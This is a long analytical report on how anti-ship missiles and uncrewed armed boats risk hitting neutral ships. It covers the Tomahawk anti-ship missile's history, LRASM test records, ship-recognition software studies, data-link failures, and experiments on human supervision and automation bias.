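Merchant ships concentrate in shipping lanes, outside ports and around fishing grounds. Suppose that nine circles in ten contain no neutrals and the tenth has ten times the average density, so that the overall average is still one ship per 100 square nautical miles. The average wrong-ship share at 30 minutes then falls from 12 per cent to about 6 per cent, because most shots endanger no neutrals. In the busy circle, though, it is 64 per cent, so a shot across a shipping lane would be more likely to go for a neutral than for the target. The average makes the missile look safer than the uniform model suggests, so commanders need the figure for the area they are firing into.

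The traffic figure can also be wrong. In 1988 a US Navy missile hit the Jagvivek in waters that the Navy had closed to merchant ships, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Missile Kills Merchant Ship's Crewman*. A planner who relied on the closure would have entered zero neutral ships and calculated no risk to them.

Another weak assumption is that the software's errors are independent. A false-acceptance rate of 5 per cent could mean that the software errs at random on one look in twenty, or that it always mistakes one type of ferry for a warship and this type makes up 5 per cent of traffic. The two give the same result for a single look at randomly mixed shipping, but they differ greatly if the missile looks twice and attacks only a ship that it accepts both times. With random errors, the software would accept a neutral ship twice in only one case in 400, and the wrong-ship share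 at 30 minutes would fall below 1 per cent. With the ferry, the second look repeats the mistake and gives no protection. As with the frigate's three barriers, two checks with the same weakness protect little better than one. The false-acceptance rate could also be far above 5 per cent on that ferry's regular route.

Correlated errors are more serious when a ship fires a salvo of several missiles at once. Suppose a ship fires four missiles, each with a 12 per cent chance of picking a neutral ship. If the four outcomes were independent, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one missile went for a neutral ship, but only about one chance in 5,000 that all four did. If the missiles always made the same choice, the chance that any went for a neutral ship would fall to 12 per cent, but all four would go for the same one. The expected number of stray missiles is about 0.5 per salvo in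 both cases, but the neutral ship's crew might survive one hit and would be much less likely to survive four.

Real salvos probably lie between these extremes, because the missiles carry the same software and search the same traffic but approach at slightly different times and angles. Scharre (2016) describes the same pattern on a larger scale in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, warning that a flaw in every weapon of one type could make many of them fail at once, with "mass fratricide" as the worst outcome. Even an accurate estimate for a single missile would not account for this risk.

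The model also leaves out friendly ships and other enemy ships. A seeker may favour the largest echo instead of being equally likely to choose any ship. This would make it more likely to hit the intended target if that were an aircraft carrier, and less likely if it were a small corvette near a container ship.

### The Tomahawk anti-ship missile

Old target reports were a serious problem for the US Navy's Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM), which combined the long range of the Tomahawk cruise missile with a radar seeker derived from the Harpoon's. According to a 2016 U.S. Naval Institute article, the TASM entered service on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983, and it flew at about three-quarters of the speed of sound. At that speed, it needed about half an hour to cover 250 nautical miles, so even a sighting made at launch would have been that old when the missile arrived. A Harpoon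 of the time needed about eight minutes to cover its range of about 60 nautical miles.

GAO, the US Congress's audit office, raised doubts before the Navy had decided on production. Its main concern in *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs* (1981) was whether the fleet could find and identify ships over the horizon. The Navy's evaluation of tests and exercises from 1978 had found this ability "seriously limited", with ship identification especially weak. Firing ships and submarines were not equipped to do this alone, so they had to combine their own sensors with remote ones or borrow scarce aircraft that had other work.

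GAO also criticised the tests meant to resolve the question because they had no specific criteria for success, took place in a structured environment and depended heavily on the chosen scenario. The table above suggests that almost any seeker could perform well in a test with a fresh sighting and little traffic, so passing would be weak evidence of how it would perform at long range in the Mediterranean. GAO recommended setting criteria and testing in more realistic conditions.

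The Navy tried to solve the problem with better data. Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), a blog post based mostly on a book by the naval analyst Norman Friedman, describes how new computers combined reports from satellites, patrol aircraft and direction-finding stations into a picture of all ocean traffic. Between sightings, the system estimated each ship's position from its last known course and speed. The delay in getting sensor data to the firing ship fell from several hours in the early 1970s to usually less than an hour.

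That was a large improvement, but it still left a long gap. With a report almost an hour old and a half-hour flight, the target could be anywhere in a circle of more than 4,400 square nautical miles, as the last row of the table shows. The crew's estimate of the target's course would have reduced this area, and planners chose the flight path to keep innocent ships out of the seeker's view. The missile also flew a search pattern, which used fuel and cut its effective range from about 450 to 250 nautical miles. An onboard receiver also checked for radar signals typical of the intended target, though it could help only if the target was transmitting.

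The blog post also reports a 1980s simulation in which the Navy wanted 90 per cent of missiles to hit the intended target. Of 139 missiles, 17 did so, 53 hit other enemy ships, eight hit neutrals and the other 61 apparently hit nothing. Only 22 per cent of the hits were on the intended target, and 10 per cent were on neutrals. Most of the wrong ships were enemy warships, which a commander might not mind hitting. But Naval Gazing gives no source for the simulation and does not describe the shipping traffic or the age of the target data, so the simulation is weak evidence about how often TASM would have hit neutral ships in a war.

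The same picture of ocean traffic worked much better for enforcing the blockade of Iraq during the 1991 Gulf War, when coalition navies used it to direct ships and aircraft to suspicious vessels. An hour-old report is good enough to send a boarding party, because the sailors can check the ship when they arrive and leave if it is the wrong one.

### Why the Navy gave it up

In 1994 the Navy removed all its TASMs from warships, according to CSIS, and later converted them into another version of the Tomahawk. The reasons are less certain. The U.S. Naval Institute article says that the fleet could not identify and target ships several hundred miles away at the time, and that a fast ship could move a long way during the missile's flight.

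In *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 2*, an essay for the maritime security website CIMSEC, Filipoff lists two arguments for the withdrawal and calls both ill-conceived. The first is that the Navy could not find targets at the missile's full range, and the second is that the missile's seekers were unsuited to crowded waters where enemies and non-combatants mixed. He replies that even a shorter usable range would have been far better than Harpoon's, and that a war with the Soviet Union might have meant fighting in crowded waters such as the Baltic anyway.

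His first reply is good, since a captain can decline a long shot and still use the missile for shorter ones. The second explains why the Navy might have needed such a missile in crowded waters, but doesn't make it safer for the ships there. A stronger objection to the seeker argument is that the Navy kept Harpoon, which used the same seeker technology. If the seeker had been the main problem, the Navy should have dropped Harpoon too. The other missile's longer flight and larger search area are a more plausible reason for treating the two differently.

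Filipoff's source for the targeting argument is the U.S. Naval Institute article, so the two accounts are not independent. Neither quotes the Navy's reasons. Naval Gazing also describes dissatisfaction with the missile's accuracy but links the missile's withdrawal to the end of the Cold War. The timing favours this explanation. The targeting data had been worse in the 1970s, when the Navy was developing the missile, but the Navy withdrew it only after the Soviet fleet had stopped being the main threat. The land-attack Tomahawk had meanwhile proved effective against Iraq, which gave the Navy another use for the airframes. Well-documented doubts about old target reports probably made the decision easier, but there is not enough evidence to say that they caused it.

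The US Navy has since returned to the idea with the Maritime Strike Tomahawk. Sauer and Fabey (2026), in *US forces employ suspected new variant of Tomahawk cruise missile*, describe an official photograph from the Iran war of a destroyer launching a black Tomahawk that may be this version. The photograph does not establish the missile's version or whether its target was a ship.

Newer land-attack Tomahawks have a two-way satellite link that lets a crew redirect them in flight. For an anti-ship missile with such a link, the age of the last update would matter more than the age of the sighting at launch. An update ten minutes before the missile begins its search would move a shot from the bottom row of the table to the top one. This assumes that the link works and that someone is watching the target. Filipoff notes that slow, long-range missiles depend more on such updates.

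## Tests of ship-recognition software and armed uncrewed vessels

The calculations above used invented error rates for recognition software. Real rates would have to come from tests. There is little public evidence because researchers mostly test their software on pictures of civilian ships, and navies, which test real missiles, keep most of the results secret.

### How recognition suffers when the conditions change

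Much of the published work uses satellite images from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image from radar echoes collected along the satellite's path and works at night and through cloud. A missile's seeker views a ship from much lower down and for a much shorter time, so its error rate can't be determined from these studies. They do show how a change of sensor affects recognition software.

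Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, tested how well six pretrained models could sort ships in radar images into cargo ships, tankers and fishing boats. They used two public image collections, one from a Chinese satellite with a resolution of about 1.5 metres and one from a European satellite with a resolution of about 20 metres. They reported accuracy, the share of all images labelled correctly, and balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for the three classes so that a common class cannot dominate the score.

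When the training and test images came from the same collection, the best model had a balanced accuracy of 73 per cent on the sharper images and 53 per cent on the coarser ones. The researchers then tested each model on the collection it had not trained on. The best model's balanced accuracy fell to 37 per cent in one direction and 32 per cent in the other, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

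One of the other models still had an accuracy of 64.5 per cent after the switch, but it labelled almost every ship as cargo. It recognised none of the tankers and about 0.3 per cent of the fishing boats. Cargo ships made up 64.5 per cent of the test images, so labelling every image as cargo would have given the same accuracy.

Awais and colleagues also removed one class at a time from the training data to test whether the models' uncertainty would be higher for kinds of ship they had not been trained on. They measured how often an unfamiliar ship got a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one, so 50 per cent is chance. The best score for tankers in the sharper collection, based on distance from the training examples, was right 88 per cent of the time, but the same method was right only 48 per cent of the time for tankers in the coarser collection. The models' ordinary confidence was sometimes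 worse than chance as a guide. In the sharper collection, it tended to be higher for the unfamiliar tankers than for the familiar ships. A weapon designed to hold back when uncertainty is high depends on a score like this, and the score would need to work for ships missing from the training data.

Recognition accuracy also depends on the viewing angle. Long-range radars often reduce a ship to a range profile, which records the strength of the echo at each distance along the line of sight. Ignoring width, a 200-metre freighter seen from 60 degrees off its bow takes up about 100 metres of the profile, much like a 100-metre warship seen head-on. In *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness*, Brient, Velasco-Forero and Kassab (2026) trained software to recognise individual ships from real profiles, using one collection of 100 ships and another of 93. From a single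 profile, their best type of network identified the correct ship 64 per cent of the time in the first collection and 74 per cent in the second. Giving the network the true viewing angle raised these figures to 74 and 79 per cent. When the angle was estimated from the ship's movements, the gain was only about three percentage points in both collections.

Sequences of profiles did much better, reaching 97 per cent in the first collection with estimated angles and 90 per cent in the second. But the researchers distrust the higher figure because some ships in the first collection may appear mostly at particular angles, so the software could have learned which angle goes with which ship. The test also included only ships from the training data, and a merchant ship that enters the search area may not be in that data. The researchers estimated the angles from positions that the ships had broadcast,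 but a warship trying to avoid a missile would probably not broadcast its position.

Rough seas also hinder the earlier step of detecting a ship by radar. *A Robust Learning Framework for Deep-Learning-Based Radar Target Detection* (2026) reports that a detector trained on partly mislabelled data became less robust as the sea got rougher, because echoes from the waves masked the target's. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) uses three days of measurements from a coastal radar in China, in slight to rough seas. Its four targets are a passing cargo ship, two steel buoys and a simulated target added to the data. These data are enough to study the effect of waves, but with only one real ship they provide almost no evidence about telling ships apart.

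How much recognition performance drops when conditions change depends on the model, the pair of sensors and even the direction of the switch between them, and none of these studies gives a single figure for it. A navy would therefore have to test the software in bad weather and at awkward angles, rather than subtract a standard allowance from a laboratory score.

### The error that an average hides

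Overall accuracy does not show which ships the software misidentifies. Suppose that software sorts 1,000 pictures, half of warships and half of civilian ships, and gets 98 per cent right. If all 20 mistakes were warships that it rejected, it would waste some missiles. If they were all civilian ships that it accepted as warships, it would have misidentified 4 per cent of the civilian ships. If 25 of the pictures showed one class of ferry and all 20 mistakes were among them, it would have taken that ferry for a warship four times out of five.

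The key measure for the safety of other shipping is the share of civilian ships that the software accepts as warships, broken down by ship type, because even a small error rate produces many mistakes in busy water. Testers cannot measure this with most public image collections, because they contain no warships. The infrared and visible-light images in *Unified Restoration-Perception Learning* (2026) show cargo ships, fishing boats, sand dredgers and speedboats. A thermal-image contest described in *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (2026) had only two classes, "vessel" and "navigational object", which are suitable for avoiding collisions but not for choosing targets.

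Some public radar images include warships. *Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition* (2025) uses a satellite collection with aircraft carriers, amphibious ships and destroyers among its seven classes. Infrared images of warships are harder to get because navies treat them as sensitive. Researchers therefore often train software on computer-generated images, and *Deep learning for automatic target recognition* (2020) says this makes it uncertain how well the results carry over to real ones. Navies and manufacturers presumably have better data, but outsiders cannot check what they have done with it.

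Counting images instead of ships also exaggerates how much a test has covered. According to *LSFDNet* (2025), one public infrared collection has 1,044 pairs of images but only 28 different ships. If software identified all 28 correctly, its error rate on new ships could still be as high as 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent would require testing the software on about 300 different ships without an error, and those ships would have to resemble the traffic where the navy meant to use the weapon.

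### What is public about LRASM

Lockheed Martin promotes its Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) partly for its ability to recognise its assigned target. US Navy fighters and Air Force bombers launch the missile, which flies to a set point using GPS, then uses its own sensors to locate, identify and steer towards the target. In an early test described by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the bomber sent updated target data during the flight. The missile then found and verified the ship by itself and hit it at the planned point.

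The best public record on the missile comes from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. DOT&E's yearly reports include a few pages on the missile, titled after the Navy programme that bought it, *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1*. The American fiscal year starts in October, so fiscal 2024 began in October 2023.

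| Fiscal year | Missiles fired | Conditions and results |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 | First free flight of the Navy and Air Force test programme |
| 2018 | 8, in six flights | Hit a moving ship target "with limitations"; "partially successful" overall |
| 2019 | 4, in three flights | Two hardware failures; no realistic operational environment |
| 2020 | 1 | Live firing during an exercise |
| 2022 | 3 | Inert warheads against uncrewed moving targets |
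| 2024 | 5, in two events | Hits under "benign" conditions |

This comes to 21 or 22 missiles, because the flight listed for 2017 may also be in the 2018 total. No shots are on record for fiscal 2021, when the Navy was flying new components on a test aircraft. The report for 2023 mentions one test event, but it is unclear from the report whether that event included a launch.

The reports for fiscal 2018, 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2024 do not mention neutral ships near the target. Navies normally clear other traffic from a firing range, so there were probably few or no other ships the missiles could have selected. According to Defence Blog's *Lockheed Martin’s Long Range Anti-Ship Missile marks another successful flight test*, Lockheed said two missiles flew against "multiple maritime targets" in one test, but that does not mean the test included a ship to avoid. GAO made a similar complaint about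 the tests of the Tomahawk anti-ship missile in 1981.

Even if a neutral ship had been present on each of the roughly 20 shots and no missile had targeted it, the true chance of a missile targeting the neutral ship could still be as high as 13 per cent. That calculation treats all the missiles as identical, although the Navy changed the hardware and software between versions.

Computer simulation could fill this gap, since testers can add as many ferries as they like. But the simulation has to match the real missile, and the Navy has struggled to show that it does. In its report for fiscal 2018, DOT&E called the approval of the simulation "at risk" because the missile's radio-frequency sensor was hard to model. In 2022 the Navy had too few real flights to check the simulation against, and DOT&E was still telling it to complete the work in the report for 2024.

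The Navy put an upgraded version, LRASM 1.1, into service in November 2023, about eight months before its dedicated operational testing began. A year later, DOT&E wrote that there was not enough data to judge its operational effectiveness. The office's reports on the decisions to field the missile are classified, as are further details of the sensor problem, and it planned to classify the final evaluation. Those documents may describe tests with neutral ships, simulated or real, but they may also include bad results, so their existence is little reason for reassurance or alarm.

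After a launch from a bomber, a Lockheed manager said the missile had "proven itself in six consecutive flight missions", according to Defence Blog's *Lockheed Martin’s long range anti-ship missile marks sixth successful flight mission*. This is more confident than the office's "partially successful" but does not really contradict it, because a company can count a flight as a success when the missile hits the target and meets the test's objectives, while an operational tester also asks whether those objectives reflected wartime conditions.

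Other military systems share LRASM's testing difficulties. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rated the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations of military systems, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. It lists unrealistic conditions on test ranges, safety restrictions and unvalidated models among the common limitations. Safety restrictions are a problem for testing anti-ship missiles because the rules that protect ships during a test also prevent testers from finding out whether the missile would have hit them.

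There may also be less outside checking. In May 2025 the US defence secretary ordered the office's civilian posts cut from 126 to 30, according to a GAO audit covered in Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast-track routes.

### Missiles and guns on boats without crews

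In September 2021 the US Navy's uncrewed ship Ranger fired an SM-6, a missile designed mainly for air defence that can also hit ships, from a launcher in a container. The next well-documented American launch was at RIMPAC 2026, a large multinational exercise near Hawaii, where a Saildrone Surveyor, an uncrewed boat with a sail, fired two Joint Air-to-Ground Missiles (JAGM), according to TechRadar's *Lockheed carries out missile launches directly from a drone boat* (2026). The article calls this the first missile launch from an uncrewed surface vessel, but it also describes the Ranger's launch five years earlier.

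The JAGM weighs about 50 kilograms and reaches about 18 kilometres, so it threatens small boats and drones more than warships. A carrier strike group coordinated the demonstration, fire control ran through a remotely operated Navy system, and people made the decision to fire. The missiles flew on targeting data for a simulated fast boat, so the demonstration tested whether the launching boat could receive a launch order and target data and then fire the missiles. Nobody had to decide whether a real contact was an enemy, the decision that the crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg got wrong.

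TechRadar reports that Ukraine's Magura drone boats have shot down Russian helicopters, and perhaps a fighter jet, with adapted air-to-air missiles.

BAE Systems, a British arms manufacturer, has demonstrated its control system with a gun instead of a missile. Naval Today reports that the company fitted the system to a 14-metre Omani speedboat. In one scenario, the boat patrolled an area, picked out a simulated threat and chased it. In the other, a person identified the target as a threat and approved the attack, and the system then aimed and fired the gun from about a kilometre away. BAE says the gun was allowed to fire only at the designated target.

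The company also claims that its system hit the target directly at that distance and used less ammunition than a former Royal Marine working the gun by hand, who had to close to about 500 metres for comparable results. The comparison seems to rest on one gunner, and Naval Today does not give the number of rounds fired or missed. Better aim would help to protect a fishing boat only if the person approving the shot had identified the target correctly.

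### What a successful demonstration proves

A demonstration can show that something is possible. The one at RIMPAC showed that a small uncrewed boat can be stable enough to launch a missile and can receive a remote order. Demonstrations can also reveal faults, which is a good reason to hold them.

Three launches are too few to show that accidents are rare. Even if the Ranger's launch and the two from the Saildrone all went as planned, the chance of an accident per launch could still be as high as 63 per cent. Nobody thinks the chance is that high, but that belief rests on engineering and on experience with other launchers. As with the frigate's drills, lowering the upper limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 accident-free launches, and no navy will fire that many missiles from drone boats.

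The same arithmetic applies to tests in which a vessel only sails. The South Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai and the American company Anduril showed the US Navy an autonomous 368-ton vessel near Long Beach, which was monitored in real time from control stations on shore. The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy* reports that the trial lasted about 3.5 hours and included emergency responses to system failures. If no unplanned failure happened, the true rate of such failures could still have been about one every 70 minutes.

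These limits are probably too generous. They depend on the demonstrations being a fair sample of ordinary use, but the organisers choose the day, route and target, and can call a demonstration off if something looks wrong. The engineers had presumably prepared for the failures in the Long Beach trial. The trouble on the Jin Jiang came from a borrowed panel, an absent chief and a misunderstanding about the inspection, a combination that organisers would be unlikely to include in a demonstration.

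### Breakdowns in trials and in war

Reuters reported in August 2025 that two US Navy trials had gone wrong that summer. In one, a drone boat stalled, and while officials were dealing with a software fault, another manufacturer's boat ran into its side and went over its deck. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The support boat's captain was rescued from the water. Unnamed sources blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and the separate software meant to steer them.

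Neither accident involved a missile, and prototypes are expected to fail during trials. Still, the towing accident resembles an unintended launch, because people were working close to a machine they believed was passive when it acted. The collision shows that stopping, the usual safe response to a fault, isn't always safe at sea, since other boats running on autonomous software may not avoid a stalled one.

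By mid-2026 the US Navy was using uncrewed vessels in a war. Military Times reports that a Corsair, a small uncrewed vessel, helped recover two American service members after a helicopter went down near the Strait of Hormuz in June. A month later, three Corsairs struck a maintenance facility for submarines and ships at Bandar Abbas. CENTCOM called the strike the first American use of sea drones in combat. The target was a fixed site on land, so the strike provides little evidence about ship recognition.

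In October 2026 the acting Navy secretary announced that the Theodore Roosevelt carrier group had deployed with an uncrewed surface vessel. According to Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*, the Navy has not disclosed which vessel it is or what it carries, though the secretary added, "Imagine having more guns out there". It is therefore not yet publicly known whether the vessel has a launcher.

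War has also exposed uncrewed craft to capture, which would be much more serious if the vessel carried live missiles. Iran said in September that it had seized an American underwater drone after a malfunction. CENTCOM described the drone as an older model without sensitive data. It also said that two Iranian boats later tried to seize a Saildrone in the strait and that American forces destroyed the boats.

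Joshua Tallis, a naval analyst, told Military Times that the public examples from the war should count as "an iterative learning moment". He thinks uncrewed vessels have proved useful for surveillance, but that there is not yet enough evidence of a real change in their use for strikes.

### When the data link fails

If the radio link to an uncrewed launcher fails, what happens next depends on how far the attack has got.

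A failure is easiest to handle if it happens before anyone has approved a shot. The boat has no order to fire, and its designers can make holding fire the default. The main danger then is that the boat may drift into traffic or be captured by an enemy with its missiles on board.

A link failure just after approval is harder to handle. Suppose an operator approves an attack on a ship, but the link drops before the order reaches the boat and delivers it only when it returns ten minutes later. By then a target making 25 knots could be more than four nautical miles away and a ferry could be where it was, so the order may no longer be right. Designers can make every approval expire after a short time, but they have to choose that time, and a commander who has lost several shots to expired approvals will want a longer one.

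The confirmation may also get lost. If the operator sends an order and hears nothing back, the boat may never have received it, or it may have fired and its reply did not get through. On a crewed ship, someone would notice that the missile had gone. If the operator repeats the order, the boat may fire a second missile. Numbering each order, so that the boat carries it out only once, prevents the second launch but does not tell the operator whether the first one happened. Computer scientists have proved that this uncertainty is unavoidable: two parties with only an unreliable link between them can never both be sure that they have agreed, however many confirmations they exchange.

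Once the launch sequence has started, a remote operator can cancel it only if the communications link works. The sailor on the Jin Jiang pressed "cancel" too late at his own console, and an operator across an ocean would be even later. A link outage also removes the operator's view of the target and any warning that the launcher is in the wrong state, which makes it a common-cause failure, like leaving the console in combat mode.

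A poor link can be worse than none, because the operator may not realise that the picture is old. A ship at 25 knots moves almost 400 metres in 30 seconds, which matters little for a tanker alone in open water but a lot for a patrol boat among fishing boats.

A suspect missile is also harder to deal with on a vessel with no crew. When a missile booster on the Niels Juel seemed to be armed in 2024, specialists spent an afternoon establishing that it was not. On an uncrewed boat far from port, someone would first have to get there and climb aboard next to a missile that might launch. Most of the known unintended launches happened during tests and repairs, which technicians will still carry out on uncrewed vessels in harbour.

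The simplest rule would be to forbid a boat from firing without a working link. This would prevent many of these accidents, but an enemy could then disarm the boat by jamming the radio. Distance adds to the problem. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, has contrasted the use of uncrewed systems in Ukraine with having to cross 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific. His February 2026 instructions to the fleet foresee "Delegated Autonomy Levels", which Military Times describes as defining what a crewed or uncrewed unit may do on its own. The levels depend partly on how well the unit can sense its surroundings, work out what matters and act without waiting for headquarters.

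Caudle's public statements do not make clear how these levels would apply to firing a missile. If a boat may fire only while connected, the Navy needs a reliable link and an attentive person at the other end. If it may fire after losing contact, nobody can catch a mistake by the recognition software, and public tests do not come close to showing that the software can work without a person checking it.

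## Experiments on how well people supervise automated weapons

A rule that a drone boat may fire only while someone is watching works only if that person can stop a wrong shot. To do that, the supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand what the contact really is, decide to intervene and act, all before the weapon is committed. Experiments can test these steps, but most did not use naval officers, and no participants were in danger.

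### How much time there is to intervene

A missile flying at 300 metres per second reaches a ship about 83 seconds after the ship detects it at 25 kilometres. If the ship has to destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres away, it has about 67 seconds to do so. An interceptor averaging 900 metres per second takes about 6 seconds to travel that far, so it has to leave by the 61st second. If the software needs the first 10 seconds to establish a steady track, the supervisor has about 51 seconds for judgement. Allowing time for a second shot, including five seconds to see that the first one missed, reduces this to about 37 seconds.

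These assumptions are only illustrative, and less favourable ones quickly reduce the time to judge. Against a missile flying at 620 metres per second, roughly the speed of the one that the Taiwanese corvette launched in 2016, the crew would have about 17 seconds, even with no time reserved for a second shot. If four slower missiles appeared together and an operator needed 20 seconds to judge each one, the operator would finish the last about half a minute too late.

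If a supervisor hesitates until time runs out, a weapon that needs approval will not fire, and a real missile may hit the ship. A weapon that fires unless somebody vetoes the shot will fire, and may kill a friendly pilot.

Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, argues that policies requiring human judgement rest on outdated assumptions about the time available. The paper, written at the US Naval War College, opens with a fictional attack on an American destroyer in the South China Sea. The captain has set the ship's combat system to require an operator's permission to fire, as is usual in peacetime, and when the alarm sounds the missiles are less than five seconds away. At three times the speed of sound, they would take about 25 seconds to cover 25 kilometres. Montgomery does not say when the radar first detected them, so the story does not show that automatic firing would have saved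 the ship. Montgomery also gives a good reason to keep requiring permission, which is that China could mistake an accidental shot for an attack.

A crew firing at a distant ship usually has much more time to decide. If a frigate has found an enemy corvette 100 kilometres away and nobody is shooting at the frigate, the commander can send a helicopter for another look. That would also give the missile a more recent position for the target, making it much less likely to go to the wrong ship. The enemy might fire first, but the commander has minutes to weigh that risk. Experiments that give people a few seconds to decide therefore resemble air defence much more than an attack on a ship.

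### Naval officers in a simulator

After the Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, a congressional investigation suggested that emotional stress might have contributed. The US Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the programme's early simulator tests and the display researchers designed to correct the problems they found.

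In the early tests, experienced officers using standard displays periodically lost track of what was happening. They confused track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, misremembered whether a contact was climbing or descending, and sometimes attributed one contact's past behaviour to another. Some kept their first assessment of a threat for the rest of the scenario, whatever they learned later. The crew of the Vincennes had made very similar mistakes, but these officers were safe in a laboratory, so fear is evidently not needed to produce such errors, though it may make them more common.

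The way officers assess contacts helps to explain why their first impressions last. An analysis of their work found that in 87 per cent of exchanges about assessing a situation, officers matched events to something they had seen before, while in only 12 per cent they constructed a new explanation. Matching is fast and usually works, but officers may mistake an airliner for an attacking fighter if it partly resembles one.

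The new display was meant to leave the decision to the officers while giving them less to remember. It showed a contact's altitude history as a graph, so they didn't have to recall earlier readings. In the later version, an arrow showed whether the contact was climbing or descending, and another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment and the assumptions needed to believe it. For example, treating an aircraft as a threat may require assuming that it is armed, which a friendly pilot could go and check.

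Eight expert teams, built around a ship's captain and the tactical action officer, tried an earlier version of the display. Each team worked through four simulated peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous contacts, two with the display and two without. With the display, the teams needed significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified more critical contacts early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. Comparing each team with itself suited such a small sample because it removed differences in skill between teams. However, the researchers could not separate the effects of the display's parts, and later dropped one that the officers disliked.

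None of those three results shows how often teams fired at a friend or a civilian. Acting against more real threats helps protect the ship, but a display that makes officers quicker to act might also make them quicker to act against an airliner. Sixteen runs with the display are too few to show whether it does. Even if no team had fired at a friend or a civilian in those runs, the true rate could still have been as high as 17 per cent of runs.

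The programme's last experiment combined the display with training. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith planned to compare eight teams that had both with eight that had neither. Each team had six naval officers from the Surface Warfare Officers School. The training took about five and a half hours and included a computer course on decisions, a workshop on teamwork and simulated missions that the team could pause and replay afterwards. One of the problems they replayed involved a rule that the crew should not warn an aircraft until it leaves its own country's airspace, even though it may come within weapons range of the ship before then.

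A later analysis found that the combination improved decisions. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the content of the training, because the trained teams took part for two days and the others for one. The plan also describes practice with ambiguous contacts and teamwork, but not with faulty equipment, so it does not show whether practice with false labels would have helped the Patriot crews in 2003.

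### Following wrong advice

The TADMUS display mostly organised information. Newer software often also recommends an answer, such as "hostile", which the supervisor can accept or reject. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, which can lead people to favour its output even when other information contradicts it. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite problem, in which people reject a machine's advice when it deserves trust.

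Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which some features were hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft. In most rounds, after giving an answer, they received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right about half the time.

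Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with a recommendation. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, people in the middle about 25 per cent and people with the most about 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn think that people with a little knowledge are overconfident about what AI can do, while people who know more understand its limits. Participants with more confidence in their own ability also switched less often. Those who had got every practice aircraft right switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who had got none right.

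In the aircraft experiment, time pressure apparently made people rely more on any adviser, not especially on a machine. The harder rounds, with more time pressure, raised switching by about 3.5 percentage points when the adviser was an AI and by about 4 points when it was a human. These rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time alone may have been even smaller. Time pressure is widely expected to make people rely more on automation, which was the main hypothesis in Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues' *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, an experiment in which a planner matches missiles to missions.

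Switching is a poor measure of automation bias, however, because half of the recommendations were right and following those was sensible. The participants also had little reason to prefer their own first answers to the computer's, because they could barely tell the aircraft apart. In the practice rounds, with no time limit, they correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, when guessing would give about 2.5.

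### Cadets compared with the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who had attended university and were no older than 25. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

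| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of counted rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch to right AI advice, share of counted rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice. They were also much better at identifying aircraft, but that probably doesn't fully explain the difference, which remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI.

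A bigger problem is that the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's understanding of AI had changed little in between. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment, which found that even modest experience with AI affects how much people rely on it, because many people gained such experience from chatbots during those three years. The public sample also came from nine countries and the cadets from one institution, so the experiment cannot show that military training caused the difference.

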